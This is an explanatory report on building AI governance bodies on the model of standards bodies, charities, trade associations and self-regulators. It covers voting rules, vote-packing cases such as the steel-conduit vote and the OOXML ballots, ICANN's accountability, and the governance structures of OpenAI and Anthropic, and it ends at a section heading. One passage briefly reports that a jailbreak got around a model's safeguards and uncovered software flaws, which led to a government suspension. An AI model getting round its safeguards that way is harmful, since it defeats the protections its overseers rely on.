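# Designing AI Governance Bodies on the Model of Standards Organizations, Foundations and Industry Self-Regulators

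## What standards bodies, foundations and self-regulators do, and why AI policy is looking at them

Standards bodies, non-profit foundations and industry self-regulators are private organizations that write, maintain or enforce rules for an industry. Engineers and companies founded most of them, to settle matters such as the thread of a screw, the format of a web page and the conduct of stockbrokers. Governments now rely on many of these organizations, and both governments and AI companies are proposing similar ones for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

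A standard is a published document that sets out how something should be built, tested or managed. It is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, distinguish technical standards, such as the USB-C connector specification, from management standards, such as ISO/IEC 27001, which covers how a company runs its information security. Lawyers use the word in nearly the opposite sense, calling a speed limit a rule and "drive reasonably" a standard. The standards that engineers write are closer to the speed limit. They are also more precise than the many declarations of AI principles, which commit a company to fairness or transparency without specifying what it must do.

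Several kinds of organization deal in such documents, or in rules that resemble them:

| Organization | Main work | Familiar example |
|---|---|---|
| Standards body | Writes and maintains standards through a published procedure | International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards organizations |
| Industry consortium | Writes specifications that its members, mostly companies, use in their own products | USB Implementers Forum |
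| Open-source foundation | Holds the trademarks, money and legal responsibility for shared software, while the software's maintainers decide technical matters | Linux Foundation |
| Self-regulatory organization (SRO) | Writes rules for its own industry and enforces them on its members | FINRA, for US brokerage firms |
| Accreditor | Formally recognizes that an assessor is competent and impartial | United Kingdom Accreditation Service |

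They differ most in what they can do to a company that ignores them. ISO can do nothing, while FINRA can fine a brokerage firm or expel it. FINRA is a supervised SRO, meaning that a government agency (here the Securities and Exchange Commission) must approve its rules or can overturn its penalties. The line between a standards body and a consortium is less clear than the table suggests, and some standards don't come from a committee. Mueller and Yoo give the example of CUDA, Nvidia's software platform for its chips, which became the industry standard for training AI models because nearly everyone used it.

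Several of these types of organization already exist in AI. ISO and its counterpart for electrical technology, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), have issued dozens of AI standards through a joint committee since 2017. The Frontier Model Forum is a small alliance of leading developers that collects safety practices, and the Agentic AI Foundation is an open-source foundation for AI agent software.

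### From a written standard to a penalty

For an electric toaster, for example, a committee at a standards body is responsible only for writing the safety standard. The standard specifies how hot the casing may get, how well the insulation must separate the user from the current, and which tests a laboratory should run to check both.

The next step is conformity assessment, which means checking a product, process or organization against a standard. A manufacturer can do this itself and sign a declaration, which is enough under European law for most household appliances. Or it can hire an outside certifier, which tests samples, inspects the factory from time to time and licenses the manufacturer to print a safety mark on the product.

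A certification mark is only as reliable as the laboratory that tests the product, and the manufacturer pays that laboratory. To address this conflict of interest, an accreditor examines the laboratory's equipment, staff and independence, and can withdraw its recognition if the work is poor.

Penalties come last, and several organizations can impose them. If a certifier discovers a cheaper, untested heating element in the toaster, it can withdraw the mark, and shops that require the mark will then stop stocking the toaster. A consumer safety agency can force a recall. The people who wrote the standard usually have no part in either decision, so a proposal to "create a standards body" for AI leaves most of the chain unbuilt.

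Even the early stages of standards work are incomplete for AI. Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, found that standards bodies had spent most of their effort on shared terminology and had recently turned to management practices, with more work still to do on measuring and testing models. Part of the difficulty, as Mueller and Yoo point out, is that AI risks are often hard to capture with simple metrics, unlike emissions from a chimney.

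### How a voluntary document becomes binding

Most standards gain their force from the market. No law requires laptop makers to support Wi-Fi, but few people would buy a laptop without it. No authority chose Wi-Fi, either. Mueller and Yoo recount that many people once expected Bluetooth to become the usual way to connect devices to a local network, but Wi-Fi won because of its range and speed. Compatibility standards need little outside enforcement because companies gain customers by adopting them.

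Safety standards often lack this property. Mueller and Yoo favor private standards for AI, arguing that industry has the expertise, that committees can revise a document faster than a legislature can amend a law, and that rival standards can compete. Yet they concede that a standard against algorithmic bias, for example, may cost a company money and bring no immediate benefit. Many of their examples of success apply only partly to AI safety because they come from the internet and wireless networking, where a company had to be compatible to sell anything.

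Purchasing rules can supply the missing incentive. When a large buyer writes a standard into its contracts, its suppliers must follow it, whatever the rest of the market does. Governments are the largest buyers, and in June 2026 Axios listed procurement guidelines, export controls and voluntary testing among the building blocks of US AI policy.

Legislators can also refer to a standard in law. Some references make the standard compulsory, as when a city adopts an electrical code that every new building must follow. The European Union prefers a looser method. The European Commission requests a harmonised standard to match a particular law, and a company that follows the standard gets a presumption of conformity: authorities must treat its product as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. A company can ignore the standard, but it must then prove compliance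 some other way, usually at greater expense and with less certainty. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are responsible for writing harmonised standards for the EU's AI Act.

Insurance and liability also encourage companies to follow standards, though less visibly. An insurer can refuse to cover a building full of uncertified wiring, and US fire insurers were early backers of the testing company Underwriters Laboratories, which is named after them. In court, compliance with a widely accepted standard can be evidence that a company took reasonable care, although Mueller and Yoo note that it does not decide the case. A company that falsely advertises compliance may also face action from the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive claims.

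A private body has the strongest authority over firms when government delegates power to it. A legislature can require the firms in a trade to join the body and obey its rules, as US law requires most brokerage firms to do with FINRA.

The possibility of direct government regulation underlies all of these. Mueller and Yoo count this threat among the most powerful forces against weak standards, because companies may accept strict rules they write themselves to avoid harsher ones from the state. For that to work, companies need some idea of what would prompt the government to act and what it would then do, which American AI companies did not have in the summer of 2026.

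### The events of June and July 2026

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework through which developers could let the government examine certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency would determine which models qualified, using a classified benchmark of their hacking ability. The order stated that the section on this framework did not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

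That clause did not affect powers the government already held under other laws. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at scale, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government's letter gave no specific details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic understood the concern to be a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. It considered the software flaws uncovered by the jailbreak minor and thought other public models could find them too. Researchers at Amazon produced the report that prompted the concern, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity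 alarm* (2026). By July 1 Fable 5 was widely available again, while Mythos 5 returned only for US organizations that the government had approved.

OpenAI went through a milder version. On June 26 it limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request, but it objected to such a process becoming the long-term default (*Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol*, 2026). It released the models generally on July 9 (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026). A White House official denied that the administration had cleared anything, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" (*Scoop*, 2026).

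Two companies had held back their best models, one under orders and one on request, and neither could point to a published test that the models had failed. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, in an argument summarized in Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), said the government had enormous power and no coherent legal framework for when to use it. Anthropic, whose complaint was narrower, accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments but wanted a transparent process, set by statute and grounded in technical facts. The administration reportedly finished its promised framework in early August and declined to publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* called the framework voluntary in name only.

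A published standard with a known test and a known assessor is an obvious answer to complaints like these, which explains much of the interest in standards bodies. AI executives raised the idea of a global forum for AI standards with Trump at the G7 summit in June. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed a standards body, and in September news outlets reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning one, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). Such a body might not have prevented the June shutdown, because the Commerce Department acted on national security grounds and no private standard can bind it unless Congress or the department itself agrees.

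### Learning from existing institutions

Peter Cihon made an early case for AI standards in 2019, before these events. His *Standards for AI Governance* presented international standards as a way to coordinate AI research and development globally. In the passages Fort quotes, Cihon observed that existing efforts dealt mainly with market efficiency and ethical concerns, and warned that they might do too little to encourage responsible deployment or bring safety specifications into basic research. Five years later, Fort still described a shortage of standards aimed at frontier safety.

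Some researchers have since drawn on precedent by collecting existing institutions and matching them to AI. In the fullest survey, *International AI Institutions*, Maas and Villalobos sort the field into seven models: building scientific consensus, building political consensus, coordinating regulation, enforcing standards or restrictions, responding to emergencies, conducting joint research, and distributing benefits. They review 35 commonly cited examples, 24 that they consider promising but underexplored, and 49 proposals for new AI institutions. Intergovernmental organizations dominate the common examples, above all the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programs, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science. ISO and the IEC are among the underexplored examples.

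That neglect looks like a mistake given Nora von Ingersleben's finding, reported in the survey, that technical experts from the United States and China readily work together on technical AI standards, while governments are much less willing to cooperate on ethical ones. Maas and Villalobos also caution that analogies with organizations founded decades ago may lead people to underestimate how much global governance has changed since. Even a close analogy can mislead about timing. Roberts, a critic they cite, notes that almost two decades of international scientific assessments preceded the IPCC, and AI has had nothing comparable.

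For *Global Governance* (2024), Microsoft brought together experts on civil aviation, nuclear energy, climate science, particle physics and finance. The company had started by asking which institution AI most resembles, but concluded that it was better to ask which functions AI governance needs and borrow each from wherever it works. It named four functions, which were managing globally significant risks, setting common standards, building scientific consensus, and widening access to resources. For example, banks must identify customers who make large transactions, to help combat money laundering. Microsoft proposed that companies renting out computing power similarly identify customers who use enough of it to train a highly capable model, which wouldn't require recreating a financial regulator.

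Microsoft sells both AI and computing power, so it has a stake in the outcome, but the argument is a good one. It also has a limit, which Microsoft's own case studies show. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets safety standards and audits countries against them, but it doesn't enforce them directly. Its member states do that by restricting access to their markets when they find another country's compliance deficient. A body that copied ICAO's standard-setting without the market restrictions would have standards but little way to enforce them. Robert Trager and colleagues avoid this problem in a proposal that Maas and Villalobos describe, in which an international body would certify countries' oversight of AI and countries without a certificate would face trade barriers.

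Whether a new AI body can perform its function depends on a few design choices. Its legal form determines who can change its purpose or overrule it. Its membership rules determine who may take part and vote, and its decision procedure determines how much agreement a safety rule needs and how long one company can delay it. Its funders may expect something in return for their money. The body also needs a source of authority, whether contracts, a statute or only its reputation, and a way to check that companies keep their promises. Each choice affects the risk of capture, in which a body comes to serve the firms it oversees, or one group of its members, instead of its stated purpose.

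## Legal form: who can change a body's purpose or overrule it

A governance body's legal form determines whom its directors must serve, who appoints them, who owns its money and property, and who can rewrite its charter. Most of the private bodies that AI governance proposals copy are non-profits, a term that in the United States covers organizations with very different obligations.

State law creates a US non-profit corporation, requires its directors to act carefully and loyally on its behalf, and sets out how it can amend its charter. Federal law exempts it from income tax if it meets the conditions of a particular section of the tax code. A non-profit can earn a surplus and pay its staff well, but it has no shareholders to pay.

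A public charity is exempt from federal income tax under section 501(c)(3) and must pursue a purpose listed there, such as charity, science, education or testing for public safety. Its income usually comes from many donors or from fees for its charitable work, whereas a private foundation typically gets its money from one family or company. A charity may lobby only a little and may not back candidates for office. If it closes, its assets must stay in charitable or public use.

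A trade association is tax-exempt under section 501(c)(6) and promotes the common business interests of an industry. It can lobby for those interests without limit, and state law often lets its members divide any remaining assets when it closes.

A project inside an open-source foundation, such as the Linux Foundation, often isn't a separate corporation, so the foundation signs its contracts. A legislature sets the purpose of a body created by statute, and can also change that purpose or abolish the body. FINRA is a mixed case because it is a private corporation whose power over brokers rests on securities law.

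| Form | Whom directors serve | Who appoints them | Who owns the assets | Who can amend the charter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public charity, 501(c)(3) | The corporation and its charitable purpose | Usually the sitting board | The corporation, for charitable use only | Usually the board, within limits a state attorney general can enforce |
| Trade association, 501(c)(6) | The corporation, which exists for its industry's common interest | Usually the members | The corporation | Usually the members or their board |
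| Hosted project | The host's directors serve the host | The project charter sets who sits on its committee | The host | The host, usually together with the project's committee |
| Statutory body | The purpose in the statute | Whoever the statute names, often a minister or agency | The body or the state | The legislature |

These rules matter only if someone can enforce them. Members of a trade association can usually sue it for breaking its own bylaws. Most charities have no members, and courts rarely allow suits by the people a charity serves. Enforcement therefore falls mainly to the state attorney general, whose staff can't monitor every charity closely.

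### The Frontier Model Forum as a trade association

The Frontier Model Forum is a 501(c)(6) organization founded in 2023, according to its page *Our mission*. It collects safety practices, advances research and helps companies and governments share information about dangers such as AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks. Executive director Chris Meserole runs it under a board of representatives from the member companies, whose fees fund it. Its *Membership* page listed six members in June 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

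These companies can change what the Forum does whenever enough of them agree. A company's representative on the board owes loyalty to the Forum. This seldom conflicts with the representative's loyalty to their employer, because the Forum's legal purpose is to serve the shared interest of companies like that employer. The two would conflict if one company wanted to keep quiet about a dangerous flaw that the others needed to know about.

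The Forum does not lobby, but its tax status would allow it to, so the board could drop this policy. The founding companies planned an advisory board of people with a range of backgrounds, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our purpose*, but advisers can't overrule the Forum's governing board.

This is a normal way to run a trade association, and competitors need somewhere to share information about threats. It becomes a problem if legislators treat the Forum's recommendations as coming from a neutral party.

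### The attempted sale of .org

A public charity has stricter limits, but they don't necessarily protect any particular activity. The .org registry is the master list of internet addresses ending in .org, which many charities use. Public Interest Registry (PIR) had run it as a non-profit since 2003 (Wccftech, *ICANN Rejects $1.1 Billion Sale of .ORG Registry to Private Firm*). In November 2019 PIR's owner, the Internet Society, a charity that promotes an open internet, proposed to sell it to Ethos Capital, a private equity firm. The $1.13 billion sale would have turned the registry, with its 10.5 million names, into a for-profit business (Murphy, 2020, *“Dangerous precedent” as ICANN rejects $1.13 billion .org buyout*).

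The Internet Society's trustees had a respectable case for the sale, which would have given their charity a large endowment in place of income that depended on one product. Charity law generally allows a charity to sell an asset at a fair price if the proceeds stay in charitable use. The .org users, who feared higher prices and a less sympathetic owner, had no vote on the sale.

The obstacle was PIR's contract with the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), the non-profit that coordinates the internet's names and numbers. PIR ran .org under that contract, and ICANN had to approve or refuse any change of control. The board's resolution, in ICANN's *Board Activities and Meetings*, framed the question as whether consent or refusal would be reasonable under the contract. ICANN asked PIR for more information in December 2019, February 2020 and April 2020. PIR answered each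 time and offered revised public interest commitments with its last answers.

In April 2020 California's attorney general, Xavier Becerra, pressed ICANN to withhold approval, as iTnews' *ICANN nixes ISOC .org deal with private equity firm Ethos Capital* reported. His office supervised the conduct of ICANN's directors because ICANN is a California charity. On April 30 the board refused consent, citing unacceptable uncertainty over the registry's future. The plan would have replaced a non-profit with a company that had investors to satisfy and $360 million of debt to service. Ethos replied that the refusal set a dangerous precedent for the industry.

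It is hard to know how much the letter mattered. Nonprofit Quarterly (2020) credited both the attorney general and public opposition. Domain Name Wire suggested that ICANN might have compared fighting Ethos in court with fighting Becerra. The refusal also wasn't final, because the resolution allowed PIR, a Pennsylvania corporation, to apply again if a Pennsylvania court approved its conversion to a for-profit company.

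The Internet Society's charitable status did not prevent its trustees from agreeing to the sale. Another organization stopped the sale by using its right to withhold consent, with encouragement from an official who had authority over that organization. Founders of an AI safety body could deliberately create a similar check. For example, a separate charity could own the body's certification mark and license it on condition that control of the body doesn't change without the charity's consent.

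### Underwriters Laboratories becomes a listed company

Underwriters Laboratories (UL) changed its form with much less opposition. For over a century it was a non-profit that wrote safety standards and charged manufacturers for testing products against them. In 2012 it moved the testing business into a for-profit company, now called UL Solutions, which listed on the New York Stock Exchange in April 2024. The company's non-profit parent, UL Standards & Engagement, sold the shares offered and kept the proceeds. It also kept control of the company through a class of stock with ten votes a share.

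On paper this protected the purpose better than the .org sale would have. The non-profit still writes the standards, and the money from the listing stays in charitable hands. But the non-profit now holds much of its wealth in stock of a company that earns fees by testing products against those standards. The company's revenue can rise when a new standard requires testing and fall when it refuses to certify a large customer's products. The non-profit controls the votes and can resist those pressures, but it would lose money by doing so.

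An AI safety body could face the same choice if its testing work became profitable. Its founders should decide at the start whether anyone may sell the testing arm, because later directors could sincerely argue that a sale would pay for more safety research.

### ICANN and the power to overrule a board

Until 2016, the US government was one check on ICANN, the body that stopped the .org sale. It held the contract under which ICANN maintained the internet's central records, and it could award that contract to someone else. Many governments disliked this, and the contract ended on October 1, 2016.

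The replacement had to work within California law. Giving ICANN legal members would have brought many statutory rights and duties, and nobody could list every internet user as a member. The designers instead used what California calls a designator, which can appoint and remove directors but lacks a member's other rights, as BTW Media explains. That designator is the Empowered Community, made up of five groups within ICANN. They represent the organizations that distribute internet addresses, the managers of country domains such as .fr, businesses and others concerned with general domains such as .com, governments, and ordinary users.

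Directors owe their duties to ICANN, even though these groups choose many of them. A group can't instruct its nominee how to vote. It has to use the powers that the bylaws give to the Empowered Community, and a proposed budget shows how they work:

1. Someone who objects to the budget files a petition with one of the five groups.
2. That group decides whether to accept the petition, then looks for a second group to support it.
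3. The groups discuss the objection with the board, usually at an open forum.
4. Each group decides by its own procedure whether to support rejection, object or abstain, and tells its representative how to vote.
5. If enough groups support rejection, the board must revise the budget, and ICANN runs on a caretaker budget in the meantime.

According to Domain Incite, any decision needs at least three groups in favor and no more than one against, so a 3 to 2 vote fails. This requires broad agreement without letting one group block the others. Rejecting a budget or recalling the entire board needs four groups in favor.

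An ordinary bylaw amendment by the board takes effect unless the Empowered Community rejects it, but a change to a fundamental bylaw, such as those that protect the Empowered Community's own powers, fails unless the Empowered Community approves it. The second rule is much safer for outsiders, because the old text stays if they are distracted or divided. The groups were still using this rule in June 2026, when they discussed at a public forum whether to approve a fundamental change (ICANN, 2026, transcript).

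People outside these groups can use the independent review process. Anyone harmed by an ICANN decision can claim that the decision broke ICANN's bylaws, and a panel of arbitrators rules on the claim. The panel's finding binds ICANN, but the panel generally can't award the claimant a domain or damages, and the board decides what to do next.

Sophia Bekele, whose organization applied to run .africa, considers this a fatal weakness. In *The IRP Docket Speaks Louder Than Theory* (2026), Bekele counts more than a dozen reviews since 2012 and argues that winning them changes little. By Bekele's account, the .africa panel found that ICANN's board had broken its bylaws, but a later court case ended on a procedural rule before the remaining evidence reached trial. Another company won its review and $235,000 in fees but still didn't get the .inc, .llc and .llp domains. The domain seller Namecheap won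 on transparency, but the disputed contracts didn't change. A case over .persiangulf ended after eleven years, when someone noticed that the claimant company had dissolved in 2018.

Stanford researcher Charles Mok gives the more favorable view in CircleID's *Do We Need Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance?* He says that internet governance is imperfect but largely works, and rejects the description of ICANN's accountability as merely performative. In a reply to Bekele, Mok accepted Bekele's examples but said that civil society had at least been part of ICANN from the beginning, which isn't true of AI governance. Neither is neutral, since Bekele lost .africa and Mok sits on the committee that nominates some of ICANN's directors.

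Bekele's cases are good evidence that claimants who win a review get weak remedies. They are weaker evidence that the board can ignore its bylaws at will, because reviews are meant to check whether ICANN followed its rules, not to decide who deserves a domain. Amazon also won a review and eventually got .amazon, although Bekele attributes the outcome to political intervention.

The Empowered Community's record is harder to judge. By the time of the .org dispute, it had used its powers only to approve directors and rubber-stamp budgets, according to Domain Incite's *ICANN refuses to release more info on .org deal*. The board may have behaved well because it feared a veto, or the Community's member groups may find it too hard to agree on using one. The .org case doesn't settle this, because the Community's power over asset sales covers ICANN's own assets, not a registry that ICANN has under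 contract.

ICANN also has an advantage that an AI body would lack, because a domain registry needs a contract with ICANN to reach the whole internet, whereas a developer can release a model without being on any central list. Bayer, in *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes*, suggests creating a similar dependency by registering the interfaces through which other software uses advanced models, possibly under a new internet domain. Violators would lose their registration. Bayer concedes that developers could use unregistered interfaces or run models privately, so the scheme would need governments or large customers to insist on registration.

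### OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's trust

Two frontier developers have given outside guardians power over their own boards. These arrangements do not oversee the industry, but they test whether a purpose written into a company's legal structure continues to guide it when a great deal of money is at stake.

Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School examined the idea in a paper described by Gioino (2026) in *Harvard Law*. They cite Ben & Jerry's as a warning. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it accepted independent directors who could override it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors decided to end sales through the company's Israeli licensee. The next year, Unilever overrode them and gave the licensee permanent rights.

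Something similar happened at OpenAI in November 2023, when its non-profit board, which had full legal control, fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all of the company's 770 or so employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within days. Most of the directors responsible then left. In Fried's view, they had damaged the safety mission they meant to protect. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) notes that an independent review attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust, not a safety concern. Either way, the directors' legal authority was little use once the staff and investors refused to accept it.

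In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation holds 26% of the shares but can appoint and remove every director. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the Foundation's safety committee can also halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds.

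These powers are stronger than those a 26% stake would normally carry. Their weakness is that most of the Foundation directors who exercise them also sit on the company's board. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the Foundation's board. Fried also expects that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to loosen the agreement if its terms made it difficult to sell shares to the public.

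Anthropic is a public benefit corporation too. Under its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before its stock market listing, its Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the directors. The trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. The seven co-founders own a single share, held through a separate company, that carries 50.1% of the vote on most other matters. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, that share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three co-founders in the company that holds it, while the Trust's share has no end date.

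Public shareholders therefore have little direct power to make Anthropic put profit first. It is less clear who can overrule the Trust. In June, Fried said that a supermajority of investors could end it, and approved of this because guardians who can lose their posts have a reason to compromise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, instead concluded from the October filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, which would make the people running the company the best placed to override it.

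Investors would find it hard to enforce the trust agreement. An investor or group must hold at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year before it can sue, Sharma (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*. At an expected valuation of $1.5 trillion, few could meet that threshold. The trustees, the company and the holder of the founders' share can also enforce the agreement. Sharma also notes that a company delaying a model still has to pay its computing bills and answer to its customers. The Trust can't remove those pressures, though it can appoint directors willing to bear them.

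### Does a non-profit form make a body independent?

People who want a non-profit to oversee AI often argue that it will be independent of the companies it oversees. They reason that a non-profit has no shareholders who could demand that it put returns ahead of safety, and that the law requires its directors to serve its stated purpose and bars them from diverting its assets.

A non-profit has no shareholders to put pressure on it, but its directors and funders still can. The Frontier Model Forum, for example, is a non-profit whose directors and money come from frontier developers. A testing company with ordinary shareholders could be more independent of those developers if none of them owned its stock or bought much from it.

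Directors must serve the stated purpose, but this duty protects the public only if the purpose is public safety. A trade association's purpose is its industry's common interest. Even in a charity, the directors interpret the purpose, and courts usually defer to them if they act carefully and honestly. The Internet Society's trustees could argue that a billion-dollar endowment would serve the internet better than owning a registry.

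The claim about legal protection is the weakest. Charity law keeps money in charitable use fairly well but does much less to preserve a particular activity. That is why UL could take its testing business public and the Internet Society could try to sell .org. Protection also depends on an attorney general noticing a problem and deciding to act.

A charity could have no shareholders, a sincere board and well-protected assets, and still not be independent, because the companies it oversees could choose its directors. To prevent this, the charter could reserve a majority of board seats for people with no material business tie to those companies, and let someone other than the companies select them. It would also need to require an outsider's consent to amend that rule, as ICANN's fundamental bylaws do, or a later board could remove it.

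## Membership: who may take part and vote

Even if a charter stops companies from choosing a body's directors, they can still control its rules. In most standards bodies, the directors manage money and procedure, while the members draft the standards and vote on them.

Members may be countries, paying organizations or interest groups. The members of ISO and the IEC are national standards organizations, one per country, so Malta's vote on a standard counts as much as Germany's. This favors governments and countries with small industries. Industry consortia admit organizations that pay a fee, which attracts the companies with the most money at stake. Some, such as the Agentic AI Foundation, also sell seats with extra rights. The Forest Stewardship Council, which sets rules for certifying well-managed forests, gives each interest group a fixed share of the vote, which protects groups with few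 members or little money. A few bodies have no members. For example, anyone can take part as an individual in the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's core protocols.

### How ISO counts votes

The joint ISO/IEC *Directives* (2026) let each country decide how closely to follow a committee. A participating member must vote on the committee's drafts and contribute to its meetings, while an observer receives the documents and may comment. A country can join, leave or switch status at almost any time. Countries that have done none of the work can still vote on a draft in its last two stages.

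A draft has to pass two tests:

- At least two-thirds of the votes cast by participating members must be in favor.
- No more than a quarter of all the votes cast, including those of other countries, may be against.

Abstentions don't count, nor do negative votes without technical comments. As ISO notes in its summary of the procedure, the second test gives a say to countries that took no part in developing the text.

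Suppose that 30 participating members and 20 other countries vote on a standard for testing AI models. All the numbers in this table are invented:

| | Original vote | Six countries that had not voted join and vote yes | Six outside countries that had already voted yes join instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participating members in favor | 18 of 30 (60%) | 24 of 36 (66.7%) | 24 of 36 (66.7%) |
| All votes against | 13 of 50 (26%) | 13 of 56 (23.2%) | 13 of 50 (26%) |
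| Result | Fails both tests | Passes | Fails the second test |

Six newcomers can therefore turn a clear defeat into a pass, but only if they add new votes to the overall count. Countries that just upgrade their status help with the first test but not the second.

Blocking a draft takes fewer recruits than passing one, which helps a company that would prefer to have no safety standard. To pass the first test, a draft needs at least two votes in favor for every vote against among participating members. A draft with 24 votes for and 10 against passes this test, but three new opponents would defeat it, because 24 of 37 is 64.9%, less than the required two-thirds.

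Under the *Directives*, a participating member that fails to vote gets a reminder, becomes an observer if it doesn't respond satisfactorily, and must wait a year before it can return. But a country that joins for one ballot can cast that vote before any of these penalties apply.

### The Forest Stewardship Council's chambers

*Learning from the past for designing AI global governance systems* (Jankovic, 2020) includes the Forest Stewardship Council among its precedents for AI governance. Forest owners, timber firms and campaign groups have developed the council's standards together since 1993. Each member belongs to one of three chambers, and each chamber has a third of the total vote. The environmental chamber is for conservation groups, the social chamber for organizations such as trade unions and Indigenous peoples' groups, and the economic chamber for businesses such as timber companies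 and retailers.

Every chamber also has a northern half, for members from richer countries, and a southern half, for members from poorer ones. The two halves have equal voting power, however many members each contains. The Council therefore has six groups, each with a sixth of the vote.

If the northern economic group had 200 members and the southern social group had 40, each member of the smaller group would have five times the voting weight of a member of the larger one. If another 100 northern companies joined, each member's vote in their group would count for less, but the group would still have a sixth of the total vote.

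This makes it pointless to recruit openly for your own side, but more rewarding to disguise recruits as members of another group. In the same example, 41 front organizations posing as southern community groups could outvote the 40 genuine ones and control that group's sixth of the vote. Someone has to check who members are and who pays them. Someone also has to choose the groups and their shares of the vote, and no neutral formula exists for that. A frontier AI body might reasonably treat companies that deploy models as a separate group from developers, or it might put both in a single industry group.

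### The steel-conduit vote

The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) is a private US organization whose members include manufacturers, insurers, firefighters and officials. It publishes the National Electrical Code, which most states and many cities adopt as law. The Code already allowed steel conduit, the tubing that carries electrical wires through walls and floors, and in 1980 the NFPA considered whether to allow plastic conduit too.

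After an expert panel approved the proposal to allow plastic conduit, it still needed a simple majority of the members at the annual meeting. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), Allied Tube, the country's largest maker of steel conduit, agreed with others in the steel industry to pack that meeting with new members whose only function was to vote against the proposal.

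In the oral argument transcript of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corporation v. Indian Head, Inc* (1988), Allied's lawyer gave the figures for the NFPA's vote on a proposal to allow plastic conduit. The NFPA had 31,500 members, and anyone who had belonged for 30 days could vote. Allied gathered 155 voters, including employees, sales agents and the wife of a sales director, and the steel side had 230 votes in all. The proposal lost by 394 to 390, so it would have passed if five of Allied's recruits had stayed at home. Only about 2.5% of the members voted.

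Indian Head, whose subsidiary made the plastic conduit, sued under antitrust law, and a jury set the damages at $3.8 million before trebling. Allied claimed immunity under earlier rulings that protected companies that lobby jointly for legislation. It argued that influencing the Code was equivalent to lobbying because legislatures copied the Code into law.

The Court rejected this by seven votes to two. It held that a private association whose members have economic reasons to restrain competition is not a legislature, even if legislatures routinely adopt its text. It also held that following the letter of the NFPA's rules was not enough to protect Allied, because private standards can be expected to benefit competition only if there are safeguards against bias by members with a financial interest. The ruling took away a defense from companies that use their votes to shut out a competitor,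 but it did not forbid companies from voting on standards that affect their sales.

The steel makers may have had a valid safety concern. Their lawyer cited evidence that plastic conduit was dangerous in a fire, and when the NFPA finally allowed it in 1984, it did so only for buildings of up to three stories. But the votes of people who had joined to follow instructions were not evidence of whether the product was safe.

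### The OOXML ballots

In 2007 ISO and the IEC voted on whether to make Office Open XML (OOXML), Microsoft Office's file format, an international standard. This mattered commercially because some governments wanted their documents in standard formats, and a rival format was already an international standard.

National bodies from 104 countries could vote, 41 of them as participating members, according to the announcement reprinted in Cover Pages' *Vote Closes on Draft ISO/IEC DIS 29500 Standard* (2007). OOXML failed both tests. Only 53% of participating members' votes favored it, and 26% of all votes opposed it, one point over the limit, according to Microsoft's *Voting on DIS 29500*. Microsoft (2007) nevertheless announced that 51 ISO members, with 74% of the qualified votes, had supported its format. Both descriptions are accurate. Countries outside the committee were much more likely to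 support OOXML than the participating members, which had taken on the duty of following the work.

Critics accused Microsoft of recruiting some of its support. In Sweden, a large group of companies, many of them Microsoft business partners, joined the national committee just before it voted in favor. Microsoft admitted that an employee had offered partners incentives to take part. The Swedish standards institute then annulled the vote, saying that one participant had voted twice. Several countries had also upgraded to participating status shortly before the international ballot closed.

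Leenaars (2007), in *ooXML*, an email to other Internet Society chapters, wondered how many more countries would join before the next round. BetaNews' *ISO certifies MS Office Open XML, just barely, with 75% approval* reported a final tally of 24 votes for, 8 against and 9 abstentions, again a total of 41, so the swing seems to have come from existing members that changed position after a round of revisions rather than from new ones. ISO (2008) announced that 75% of participating members' votes were now in favor and 14% of all votes were against. Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed without success, according to ThomasNet's *ISO and IEC Members approve publishing of Open XML standard*.

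The abstentions helped. The 24 supporters were only 59% of the participating members, but they were three-quarters of those that took a side.

This is weaker evidence of packing than the steel-conduit case. Opponents of OOXML lobbied too, and *OOXML* (2007), by the European digital rights group EDRi, mentions a petition against the format with more than 45,000 votes. A country may also have an honest reason to join a committee that is taking up something important, though the Swedish episode is harder to excuse.

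### Which rules stop packing

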